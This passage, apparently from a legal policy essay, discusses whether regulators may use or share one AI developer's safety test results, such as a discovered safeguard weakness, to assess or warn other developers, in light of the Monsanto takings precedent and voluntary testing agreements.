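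### Using results without publishing them

A regulator can also use one developer's results to assess another developer's model without disclosing them outside the agency. In Monsanto's case, such use could be a taking only if the 1972 promise covered the data. If the law doesn't guarantee AI developers exclusive use, a regulator can probably rely on their results without paying. This reliance would mostly help companies that host the same open-weight model.

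Regulators would more often use a result as a warning. Suppose company A tells a regulator about a new way to get past a model's safeguards, and the regulator wants to know whether company B's model has the same weakness. If the regulator runs the test itself, it may be able to tell B that its model failed without revealing everything A discovered. If it orders B to run the test, it must explain the method, which could disclose A's trade secret to a competitor. When the weakness is serious, B needs enough detail to fix it, so the regulator should share the method and deal with any claim for payment later.

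The US government's voluntary testing agreements with developers could limit its freedom to share or publish results without paying. If an agency promised not to share the results or use them to assess other companies' models, the promise would resemble the guarantee that gave Monsanto its strongest claim to compensation. An agency that wants to compare models or warn other developers should therefore reserve the right to do so in the agreement, before it receives any results.
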